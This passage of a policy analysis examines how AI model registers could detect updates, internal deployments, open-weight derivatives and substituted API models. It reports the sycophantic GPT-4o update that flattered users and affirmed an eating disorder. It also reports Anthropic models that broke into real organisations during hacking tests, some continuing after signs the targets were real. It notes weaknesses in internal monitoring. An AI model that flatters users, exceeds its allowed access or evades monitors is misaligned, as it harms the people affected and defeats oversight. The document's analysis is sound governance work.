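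Computation is a poor guide to harm, though. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example report in which fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Fine-tuning can have such an effect with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The 10% rule would also exclude the May update to Heron 3, which used about 3%, but include a long training run that only improved the model's Icelandic.

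To detect a capability gain, the developer runs the same tests on the old and new versions, with the same harness and reasoning effort. The tests need enough questions to separate a real gain from chance. Take the retrained Heron 5, whose score on a test of cyberattack skills rose from 41% to 52%. If the test has 100 tasks and the two runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

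1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points.

The 11-point rise could therefore be luck. With 400 tasks the margin of error falls to about 7 points, so the rise is probably real. This trigger misses changes in what a model tends to do, such as a new habit of deceiving users, if the model's abilities stay the same. If the tests cover general ability, it also catches harmless gains, such as better school mathematics.

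A behaviour trigger applies when a new version answers differently from the old one, whether or not its answers are better. The developer sends both versions a large fixed set of prompts and compares the answers, including how often each version refuses. A model's answers to the same prompt often vary, so the developer first has to measure how much the old version's answers differ between runs. This trigger can catch changes that nobody thought to score, but it misses any that affect only subjects outside the prompt set. It also catches harmless changes, such as a switch to shorter answers.

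Under a component trigger, the authority lists parts of the service, such as the system prompt and safety classifiers, and the developer logs every change to them. No test is needed to decide whether a change counts, so correcting a typo in the system prompt requires an entry just as rewriting it does. The trigger does not cover changes to unlisted parts, or new risks that arise without any change by the developer, such as when users discover a way around the refusals.

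A trigger based on elapsed time is easy to apply because it requires only a calendar. A review every six months would eventually catch changes that did not set off the other triggers, but a harmful update released the day after a review could go unexamined for half a year. The rule would also make a developer review a model that had not changed. A small repeat test would reduce that work. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which deals with research findings about AI models, suggests choosing a few test cases in advance and rerunning them on later versions. It combines a preset review date with other triggers, including a major successor model and a material change in tools or routing.

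None of the five triggers detects a new use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. A register of models would need a separate question about uses to detect this change.

### Matching the duty to the trigger

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different duty, to replace terms such as "material change", which current rules rarely tie to a clear behavioural threshold.

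| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full; its legal classification may also need another look |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation |
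| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval (the search that supplies documents to the model), routing, tool access, computation allowed per answer, or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal's main strength is that it requires little work for frequent events. Alder might change a system prompt every week, but logging each change would take minutes. It would need to repeat an expensive evaluation only when the tests showed a large difference. Despite its name, the capability trigger also covers refusals. If a weaker classifier lets many more dangerous requests through, the developer has to repeat the evaluation even though the model itself has gained no new capabilities.

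Abraham and Bucknall propose a framework with numerical thresholds that they describe as illustrative. They leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They also expect developers to resist precise thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and reduce their freedom to make silent updates.

Developers could also game any threshold. A developer that knows the test questions can keep the model's answers to them steady while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall reply that authorities could rotate the tests or let qualified outsiders use questions that are not public, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. If tests are rotated, a new version's score on this year's questions is little use for measuring change when the old version answered only last year's. The evaluator would have to run both versions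 on the new questions, so the developer would have to keep the old snapshot available for testing.

### Measuring how far two versions differ

A trigger based on behaviour requires a numerical measure of how much a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways to measure this change directly. The study, written for the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position.

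The method they prefer compares capability profiles. Evaluators estimate the level of difficulty a model can handle in each of four cognitive domains, taken from a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They then add up the differences between the two versions, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose Heron 3 has levels of 3.0, 3.4, 4.0 and 3.2 in January, and 3.1, 3.4, 4.8 and 3.1 in May. The distance between the snapshots is

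0.1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.0.

If the distance exceeded a threshold, the May snapshot would count as a new model, or at least meet one criterion for being new. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference, which here is 0.8. They chose the sum because it adds up over successive updates that move each capability in the same direction, so a developer could not hide a large change by splitting it into small steps, as long as evaluators kept comparing the latest version with the original.

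But the distance treats losses and gains alike. A crudely compressed copy that became worse at everything could count as a new model, while a small but dangerous gain in one domain might not. It would make sense for a safety register to look at gains in dangerous abilities separately.

The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which corrects for the agreement to be expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

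CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models. Suppose two versions each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on a third of 0.2 × 0.2:

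expected agreement = 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653

CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71.

This simple version uses only the option each model chooses. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, which is more informative but requires access that outsiders may not have.

The two versions in this example could have identical capability profiles because they are right equally often, but CAPA still shows that they differ. Its value depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose, though. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can do. They suggest that a profile could also cover a model's tendencies, but leave that for future work. Omitting tendencies is a serious gap for a safety register, since a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable.

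Testing every modified model in full would be burdensome, so the study also considers predicting behavioural change from easier measures, such as the computation or data used. Researchers would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure how much each model's profile changed. For instance, they could compress three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. If the degree of compression reliably predicted the change, a regulator could set a threshold for compression and skip most of the tests. Each method would need its own prediction, partly because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

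Pacchiardi and colleagues report no such experiments and set no thresholds, which they regard as a policy decision. Their study is therefore a research plan, and regulators cannot yet apply it as a rule. It also excludes much of what a register may want to cover. They treat quantisation as a change to the model, but new prompts and tools as changes to the system around it. Alder's new system prompt and retrained classifier in March would fall outside the framework.

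### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good test of these triggers, because the company withdrew it within days and explained what had gone wrong. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

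OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to post-training. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make the model favour some answers over others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

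OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

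A computation trigger would almost certainly have missed the update, which was a round of post-training on an existing model. A capability trigger would probably have missed it too, because the fault was in how the model treated people. OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on malicious users seeking help to cause harm. A six-month review would have come far too late.

The component trigger would have missed the harmful update but caught the new system prompt that OpenAI used to contain it, because Abraham and Bucknall's list covers the parts around the model but not the weights. Adding the weights to the list would fix this, but the log entry could still have come too late. If OpenAI had five business days after completing the rollout to log the update, the deadline would have been 2 May, after the rollback had finished.

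A behaviour trigger would have had the best chance of flagging the harmful GPT-4o update, if OpenAI had applied it before release and the prompts had included people seeking approval for bad ideas. Even then, it might not have stopped the release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and most of them would presumably have changed its answers enough to activate the same trigger. Someone would still have had to read the answers and recognise that this update was harmful.

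A notice to an authority would therefore probably not have prevented the harm. It could have helped afterwards by giving researchers and affected users the exact dates when the faulty version was in use. OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, explain their known limitations, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

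### Six updates against five triggers

The table applies the triggers to six typical updates. It assumes a computation threshold of 10%, capability tests run with the safety classifiers switched off to look for gains, and behaviour tests run on the service as users experience it. The component column uses Abraham and Bucknall's list.

| Update | Added computation | Capability gain | Shift in behaviour | Named component | Elapsed time |
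|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Yes | Very likely | Yes | No | At the next review |
| Long reinforcement learning | Yes, if it passes 10% | Likely | Likely | No | At the next review |
| Small fine-tune | No | Usually not | If the prompts cover the right subject | No | At the next review |
| Quantisation | No | No, since abilities usually decline | If the loss of precision is large | No | At the next review |
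| New system prompt | No | Usually not | Likely | Yes | At the next review |
| Weaker classifier | No | No | If the prompts include dangerous requests | Yes | At the next review |

Small fine-tunes and quantisation are the easiest updates to miss, because only the behaviour test is likely to catch them before the next review. An authority could fix this by adding the weights and their numerical precision to the list of components. The developer would then have to log all six updates, with about one line for each. The authority would still need test results to tell which of the six deserved attention.

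An update that weakens a safety classifier can make the service more dangerous for users without changing the model's capability score, because evaluators often switch classifiers off to find out what the model itself can do. The authority should therefore ask for a second set of tests with the safeguards on.

### How developers decide when to test again

Leading developers rely heavily on their own judgement to decide which updates need a new assessment. Anthropic used to have a more mechanical rule. From October 2024, it reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams test more often but less thoroughly.

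Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. An update like GPT-4o's would be unlikely to meet that test. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, but generally in the next Risk Report, so the public might not learn of a weaker classifier for months.

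OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the EU's Code of Practice in what prompts an update to a model's report and in the six-month check. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

However, the Code's exception for unchanged models depends on their capabilities, tendencies and access to tools, while OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would let the company skip the update after a change like the one in GPT-4o. The Code's fuller wording should prevail for a company that has signed it.

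OpenAI has a separate Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company planned to revise its rules after its models breached another company's systems.

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, commits the company to looking for dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability. The same criticism applies to many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, because the companies themselves decide what counts as "significant" or "material".

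### Errors in both directions

If a trigger misses a harmful update, the authority is left relying on a safety report that no longer describes the service. A trigger that covers too many updates can also reduce safety, because evaluators spend time on trivial changes and officials learn to ignore the notices. Anthropic's experience with three-month assessments is some evidence for this.

Adding more tests does not solve the problem. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests after each update, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an update that changes nothing, the chance of at least one alarm is

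1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Almost two in three harmless updates would then require a full evaluation. The authority could raise the threshold for an alarm, but it would miss more real changes. A better approach is to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new questions, before requiring the full evaluation.

Strict triggers can also delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed a full evaluation before every change to a system prompt, it could not have contained the sycophantic update on Sunday night. A register should let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately and file afterwards.

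Which updates should require a new entry or notice depends on the register's purpose. New York's law addresses catastrophic risk, so its authorities could reasonably ignore an update that makes a chatbot more flattering, but they should care a great deal about one that weakens a classifier for biological weapons. A consumer protection agency might have the opposite priorities.

### Who should decide

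Developers know their models best and can test an update before anyone else sees it, but they also want to release it. In the GPT-4o case, good user ratings outweighed testers' doubts, even at a company that takes those doubts seriously. New York and California nevertheless let large developers define "substantially modified" for themselves.

An authority has less interest than a developer in a quick release, but it also has far less information, and few authorities have the staff to judge every update. An authority could set the rules in advance and let developers apply them day to day. It would publish the list of components and the thresholds, developers would run most of the tests, and outside evaluators would run some that developers had not seen. When a developer decided that a logged change did not need a new evaluation, it would record a short reason, and officials could check a sample.

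Developers might prefer to agree on future changes in advance, as makers of medical software can. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this would work well for general-purpose models, because they know of no technique that can reliably limit in advance how much a model's behaviour will change with further training.

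Nobody yet has a good basis for choosing the thresholds. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the choice may need data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible threshold, and they did not have access to such data. A component log that included changes to the weights would help supply them. An authority could begin with the log and require before-and-after tests for a sample of updates. After a year, it could set numerical thresholds based on how many filings each would have produced and which harmful changes each would have missed.

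## Covering models before release and copies that others modify

A register that lists a model only when its developer releases it leaves out models that are still in training or used only by the developer. It also leaves out most of the modified copies that other people make of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Breaches by models under test

In July 2026, Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one was an internal research model the company did not intend to release. A register that lists models only when they are released would not have included it.

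Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left a connection open.

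Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real, but usually kept attacking when Anthropic later reran it from points in the same transcript.

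As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for general release. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three attacks, so the same weights can be more dangerous before release than after.

The breaches also went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three dates from April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July in a review of 141,006 test runs that it began after a similar incident at OpenAI. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. A reporting deadline like New York's 72 hours does not shorten such a delay, because it starts when the developer learns of the incident.

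Earlier notice to an authority would probably not have prevented the breaches either. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environments had no internet access, so a filing would have repeated their mistake unless the authority had asked for proof, which it could reasonably have done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outsiders who test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should now verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. An authority that knew about the tests in advance could have asked about all of these precautions.

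A record of unreleased models would also have made the attacks easier to trace. An investigator who noticed one of the intrusions would have wanted to know which models existed at the time and who was testing them. A list of released products would not have included the internal model or the early version of Opus 4.6.

### Before training, at first internal use or at release

An authority could ask the developer for notice before training, at first internal use, or at release. The developer knows different things at each point.

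| Moment | What the developer can report | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computation and hardware, protection for the weights, forecasts of capability | Outsiders cannot question the plan or the security before there are weights to steal |
| First internal use | Capabilities measured so far, tasks, access to tools, monitoring | Outsiders cannot assess a model that may already be writing code and training data for its successors |
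| Release | The final snapshot, its safeguards and its evaluation results | Customers and researchers cannot match the product to its tests |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for notice before training because developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it. By then, the model may have caused harm or been stolen. The 2024 paper suggests that notice could grow into a risk assessment before each large run, and eventually into prior approval like that required for rocket launches. According to the paper, this should add little work, since companies already plan such runs at length and carry out their own checks.

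A notice filed before training, as the EU's can be, describes only a plan. An authority can use it to prepare evaluators and ask about security, but not to judge the finished model.

Registering models only at release has the opposite problem, because a developer can use a model internally for months before then. Suppose that Alder starts the pre-training run for Heron 6 on 1 February. From 1 May, its engineers use an unfinished version to write code and generate training data for the next model, and on 15 September Alder releases the finished version. A register based on releases would first list Heron 6 on that date, 137 days after the internal use began. The entry would describe the finished version, although any flaws passed to the next model would have come from the unfinished one. If Alder never released Heron 6, the register would not list it.

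First internal use is probably the most useful time to notify a safety regulator, because the developer has a model to test and the public cannot yet use it. It is also the hardest time to define. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that internal systems change continuously through further training and redeployment, so there may be no natural moment to report.

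They define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. The definition applies whether or not the public can also use the model. This seems right, since a released model that rewrites the company's training code needs as much oversight as an unreleased one. However, because the definition depends on the work a model does for the company, it does not clearly cover a model that is only being tested, as Anthropic's were. A rule could close this gap by also requiring notice before the first test in which a model can act on its own without its release safeguards.

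These early notices can report only what the developer knows at the time. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as intended). After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. An early entry should therefore be easy to correct.

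### What developers could report about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about internal models under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For example, they would ask how long a model works without a human steering it, whether staff have tried to make it fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees can use it. Since answering everything would be a burden, they would give priority to four subjects:

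- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

A register would also need at least one question from the full list that is not among the four priorities: whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of a public one, or belongs to the same family. Without the answer, an authority could not connect Alder's internal version from May with the product it registers in September.

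Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the system card, because a card appears only with a release and may leave out work unrelated to that model. If Alder's last report was on 30 April, the next would be due by 29 July, 48 days before Heron 6 goes on sale. But Alder should report sooner, because using the model to generate training data is a new privileged task.

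Charnock and colleagues leave the precise definition of "significant change" to others. One proposal they discuss would require an update when a change invalidates the developer's safety case, its structured argument that the use is acceptably safe. The developer would then have to file a full report after a large jump in capability, but in a quarter with little change it would only need to do little more than confirm that the old argument still holds. This would save work, but the developer would again be judging its own changes.

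Current rules require much less detail. According to Charnock and colleagues, California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York requires similar summaries in confidence. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice must describe in the Model Report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither California's law nor the Code specifies which facts about internal deployments a developer must disclose. A summary might satisfy California's law without naming any model. The EU's description is more specific, but developers normally submit it at release, so the AI Office might first read about Alder's internal use in September.

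The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity. That duty can cover an unreleased model, but only after an incident has occurred.

Developers have a serious objection to reporting more. The reports would contain some of their most valuable secrets, yet the authority could not check most of the claims. A rival that learned of a new pre-training run, or of a large shift of computing power to internal research, might speed up its own work. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. A developer could also understate what its model can do, and no customer would be able to notice.

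To address the secrecy concern, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a short summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the details through secure channels. A developer could also tell the authority immediately which family a model belongs to and tell the public later. This is a good solution as long as the authority can protect the information it receives.

Their answer on verification is weaker, as they largely acknowledge. They point to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can evidently check a good deal when a developer gives them access, but a filing duty alone does not provide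 it.

The cost is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer must compile an inventory of its internal models. A developer without this inventory would struggle to tell investigators which model was running on a given day, so the work seems worth doing anyway.

### How one open-weight model becomes many

With open-weight models, the difficulty is that the developer loses control of what happens after release. Suppose that Alder publishes the weights of a model called Finch. Birch fine-tunes it on legal documents, and a student fine-tunes it on medical ones. Someone else merges their two versions, for example by averaging the weights, which makes four models including the original. A volunteer then quantises each of the four at three lower levels of precision, so that they run on cheaper computers. The total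 is now

4 + 4 × 3 = 16 sets of weights,

and Alder made only one of them.

Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 96 of them (19.2%). That figure does not separate Alibaba's own releases from other people's modifications, and it leaves out models below the top 500. Nobody could count every altered copy of a popular model, because some people never share the copies they make.

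Finch's hash matches only exact copies, so whoever makes one of the other fifteen sets of weights has to record its parent. The merged model has two parents, which would not fit on a form with a single box for the base model.

Most of these copies fall outside current law because few modifications meet the EU's one-third test. Chae and colleagues add that the EU exempts most models under free and open-source licences from its documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. California's threshold also excludes most open-weight models.

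### What model cards leave out

A model card is the documentation page for a model on a site like Hugging Face. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a card, and 376 had one with safety-specific fields. The second count is probably too high, because the analysis searched for keywords, including ones as general as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". The cards often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how anyone tested it. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

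Chae and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hidden heritage. A developer may train a new model on another model's answers, or use the other model to grade the new one's answers during training. The new model can then pick up the other's biases or refusal habits. Model cards rarely record these influences in a standard way, so a company that downloads the new model doesn't know what the model may have inherited.

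Their proposed safety card would record:

- the base model and its exact version, any further pre-training, any merging and the method used;
- other models that influenced this one, and whether they did so through synthetic data, distillation, imitation or feedback;
- how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether humans or AI supplied the feedback;
- how the model responds to realistic misuse, such as harmful requests disguised as fiction or spread over several messages;
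- known failures and anything the developer did not test.

Safety benchmarks are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative. The card states that its safety claims apply to only one release. Anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card and should repeat at least a few important safety tests.

These fields would give Birch's customers far more information than most current cards do. For a register, though, the template lacks a field for a hash, and its questions about lineage leave out quantisation, although that accounts for twelve of the sixteen Finch files. It is also long. A company might complete all of it, but the volunteer who compresses other people's models in the evening almost certainly wouldn't. An entry for a quantised copy might need only the parent's hash, the new hash, the method, the date and whether anyone has repeated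 the safety tests.

### Who could register a modified copy

Alder, the original developer, knows Finch best and can register its hashes on the day of release. It can't register Birch's version, which it may never hear about. Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor what others do with their models. A licence could require modifiers to report back, but about three in five of the models they studied use permissive licences, which typically leave little room for extra conditions. Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of the most common one, Apache 2.0, that would include a model card and an acceptable-use policy. The revision would help only with models released under the new terms.

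The modifier is the best source of information, since Birch knows which version it started from and what it did. But modifiers include students and anonymous volunteers in many countries, and an authority could not realistically pursue each one who fails to file a form.

A hosting site could refuse to publish a model until the uploader names its parent models. It could also calculate the hashes itself and copy the lineage automatically from the parent's model card. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites could verify some disclosures and remove models repeatedly associated with misuse. However, a site still depends on uploaders to be honest about how a model was made, and it has no control over copies that people exchange elsewhere.

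It would probably be most practical for whoever modifies a model to supply the facts and for the site hosting the copy to collect them. The authority would then need its own entries only for copies that many people use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that a legal threshold can measure a model's impact, such as its number of users, instead of its training computation. Downloads would be a rough substitute for users, since one download can serve a million people or none. But a site can count downloads easily, and a threshold based on them would exempt rarely used copies, such as a student's medical model with eleven downloads.

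The strongest objection to registering derivatives is that the dangerous ones would go unregistered. Someone who strips the safeguards from Finch to help with cyberattacks will not register the result, and can pass the files to others without using a public site. The register would then mostly record people who meant no harm, and the paperwork might discourage some of them from sharing useful work.

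Chae and colleagues reply that rules need not rely on catching every violation. Extra steps at download, reports from users and removal by hosting sites can all make misuse harder. These measures do make casual misuse harder, but they will do little to stop a determined attacker.

A better reason to register derivatives is to be able to warn their users. If researchers discover that Finch gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the student's medical model, the merged model and all their compressed copies may well have the same fault. A hospital running one of those copies might not know that the copy descends from Finch. With a record of each model's parents, the hosting site could find every listed descendant and notify the people who downloaded it, provided the site had kept their contact details.

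## Checking that the model in service is the one on record

The model name that an API returns with an answer doesn't prove which model produced the answer, because the provider sets the name. If Alder's servers ran heron-3-0115 but labelled its answers heron-3-0520, customers would see only heron-3-0520. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer whose public documents let outsiders trace an answer to the right evaluation, so a regulator needs other evidence. With an ordinary customer's access, it can only test answers. It can get technical proof if the provider cooperates, and it can inspect the provider's records if it has the legal power to do so.

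Models in service are sometimes mislabeled. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which software can call a particular model) from three resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. These resellers are much less reputable than the developers that would file in a register. The researchers treat a failed check as evidence of substitution but not proof, and a pass applies only to the time of the test.

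Asking a model what it is does little to confirm its version. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models and their compressed copies to identify themselves. The models usually gave their family name and developer, but correctly reported details such as their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A more reliable method is to collect many answers and test whether they could come from the same model as a reference set. The test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) has four steps:

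1. Choose 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, and collect about ten answers to each from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the share of positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average agreement within the reference set to the average within the API's set, then subtract twice the average agreement between the sets.
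4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce as large a result, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose that answers agree at 20% of positions within the reference set, 26% within the API's set and 18% between the sets. The distance is then

0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.10.

For two identical models, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

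At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantised or watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. It could also usually detect light fine-tuning, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time, so the 77.4% figure may not apply to other models.

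Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% significance level, repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half the tests found a difference. Eleven endpoints failed, and some were as far from Meta's published weights as a completely different model would be. Each audit cost less than $1. The test cannot show whether a failure came from compression of the model, changed settings or a software mistake.

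Outsiders can't download a closed model like Heron 3 to produce reference answers, as anyone can with Llama. An authority could instead collect answers through Alder's API on the day of registration and compare later answers with those. This would show whether the service had changed since that day, but not whether the version running that day was the one Alder had evaluated.

### Monitoring for changes

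*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that would cost about $0.14 a year to run every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. It then compares their averages before and after a given moment. In trials on five small open-weight models, the test detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

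The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, so they counted a change only if the difference passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

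*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that needs only the model's text output. The tester looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model starts giving the same token every time. The tester first records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes three more answers per prompt, or 15 requests in total. In trials on nine small models, an altered model produced a larger difference than an unaltered one about 90% of the time.

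They also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### Looking for substituted models

A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Detecting this is difficult because honest providers also run the same model in different ways, with their own temperatures (settings that control randomness), penalties for repetition and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two:

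1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs the claimed model on its own computers to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would typically write.
3. It finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, because honest settings tend to shift all the answers together.
4. It counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the number with a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest configurations.

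The company tested the audit on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous Qwen release of the same size. That is a serious weakness for a register, which has to distinguish a version from its predecessor.

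The comparison also included an adapted equality test, which detected none of the 10% substitutions once the company had calibrated it to accept the same honest variation. TokenRhythm has an interest in this result, but a test that accepts more honest variation will usually miss more substitutions. *API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of substituted models but only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. It also flagged 61% of changes between minimal and high reasoning effort. Those flags would be false alarms for a customer who only wants to check that the model is the right one, but useful for a register that records reasoning limits.

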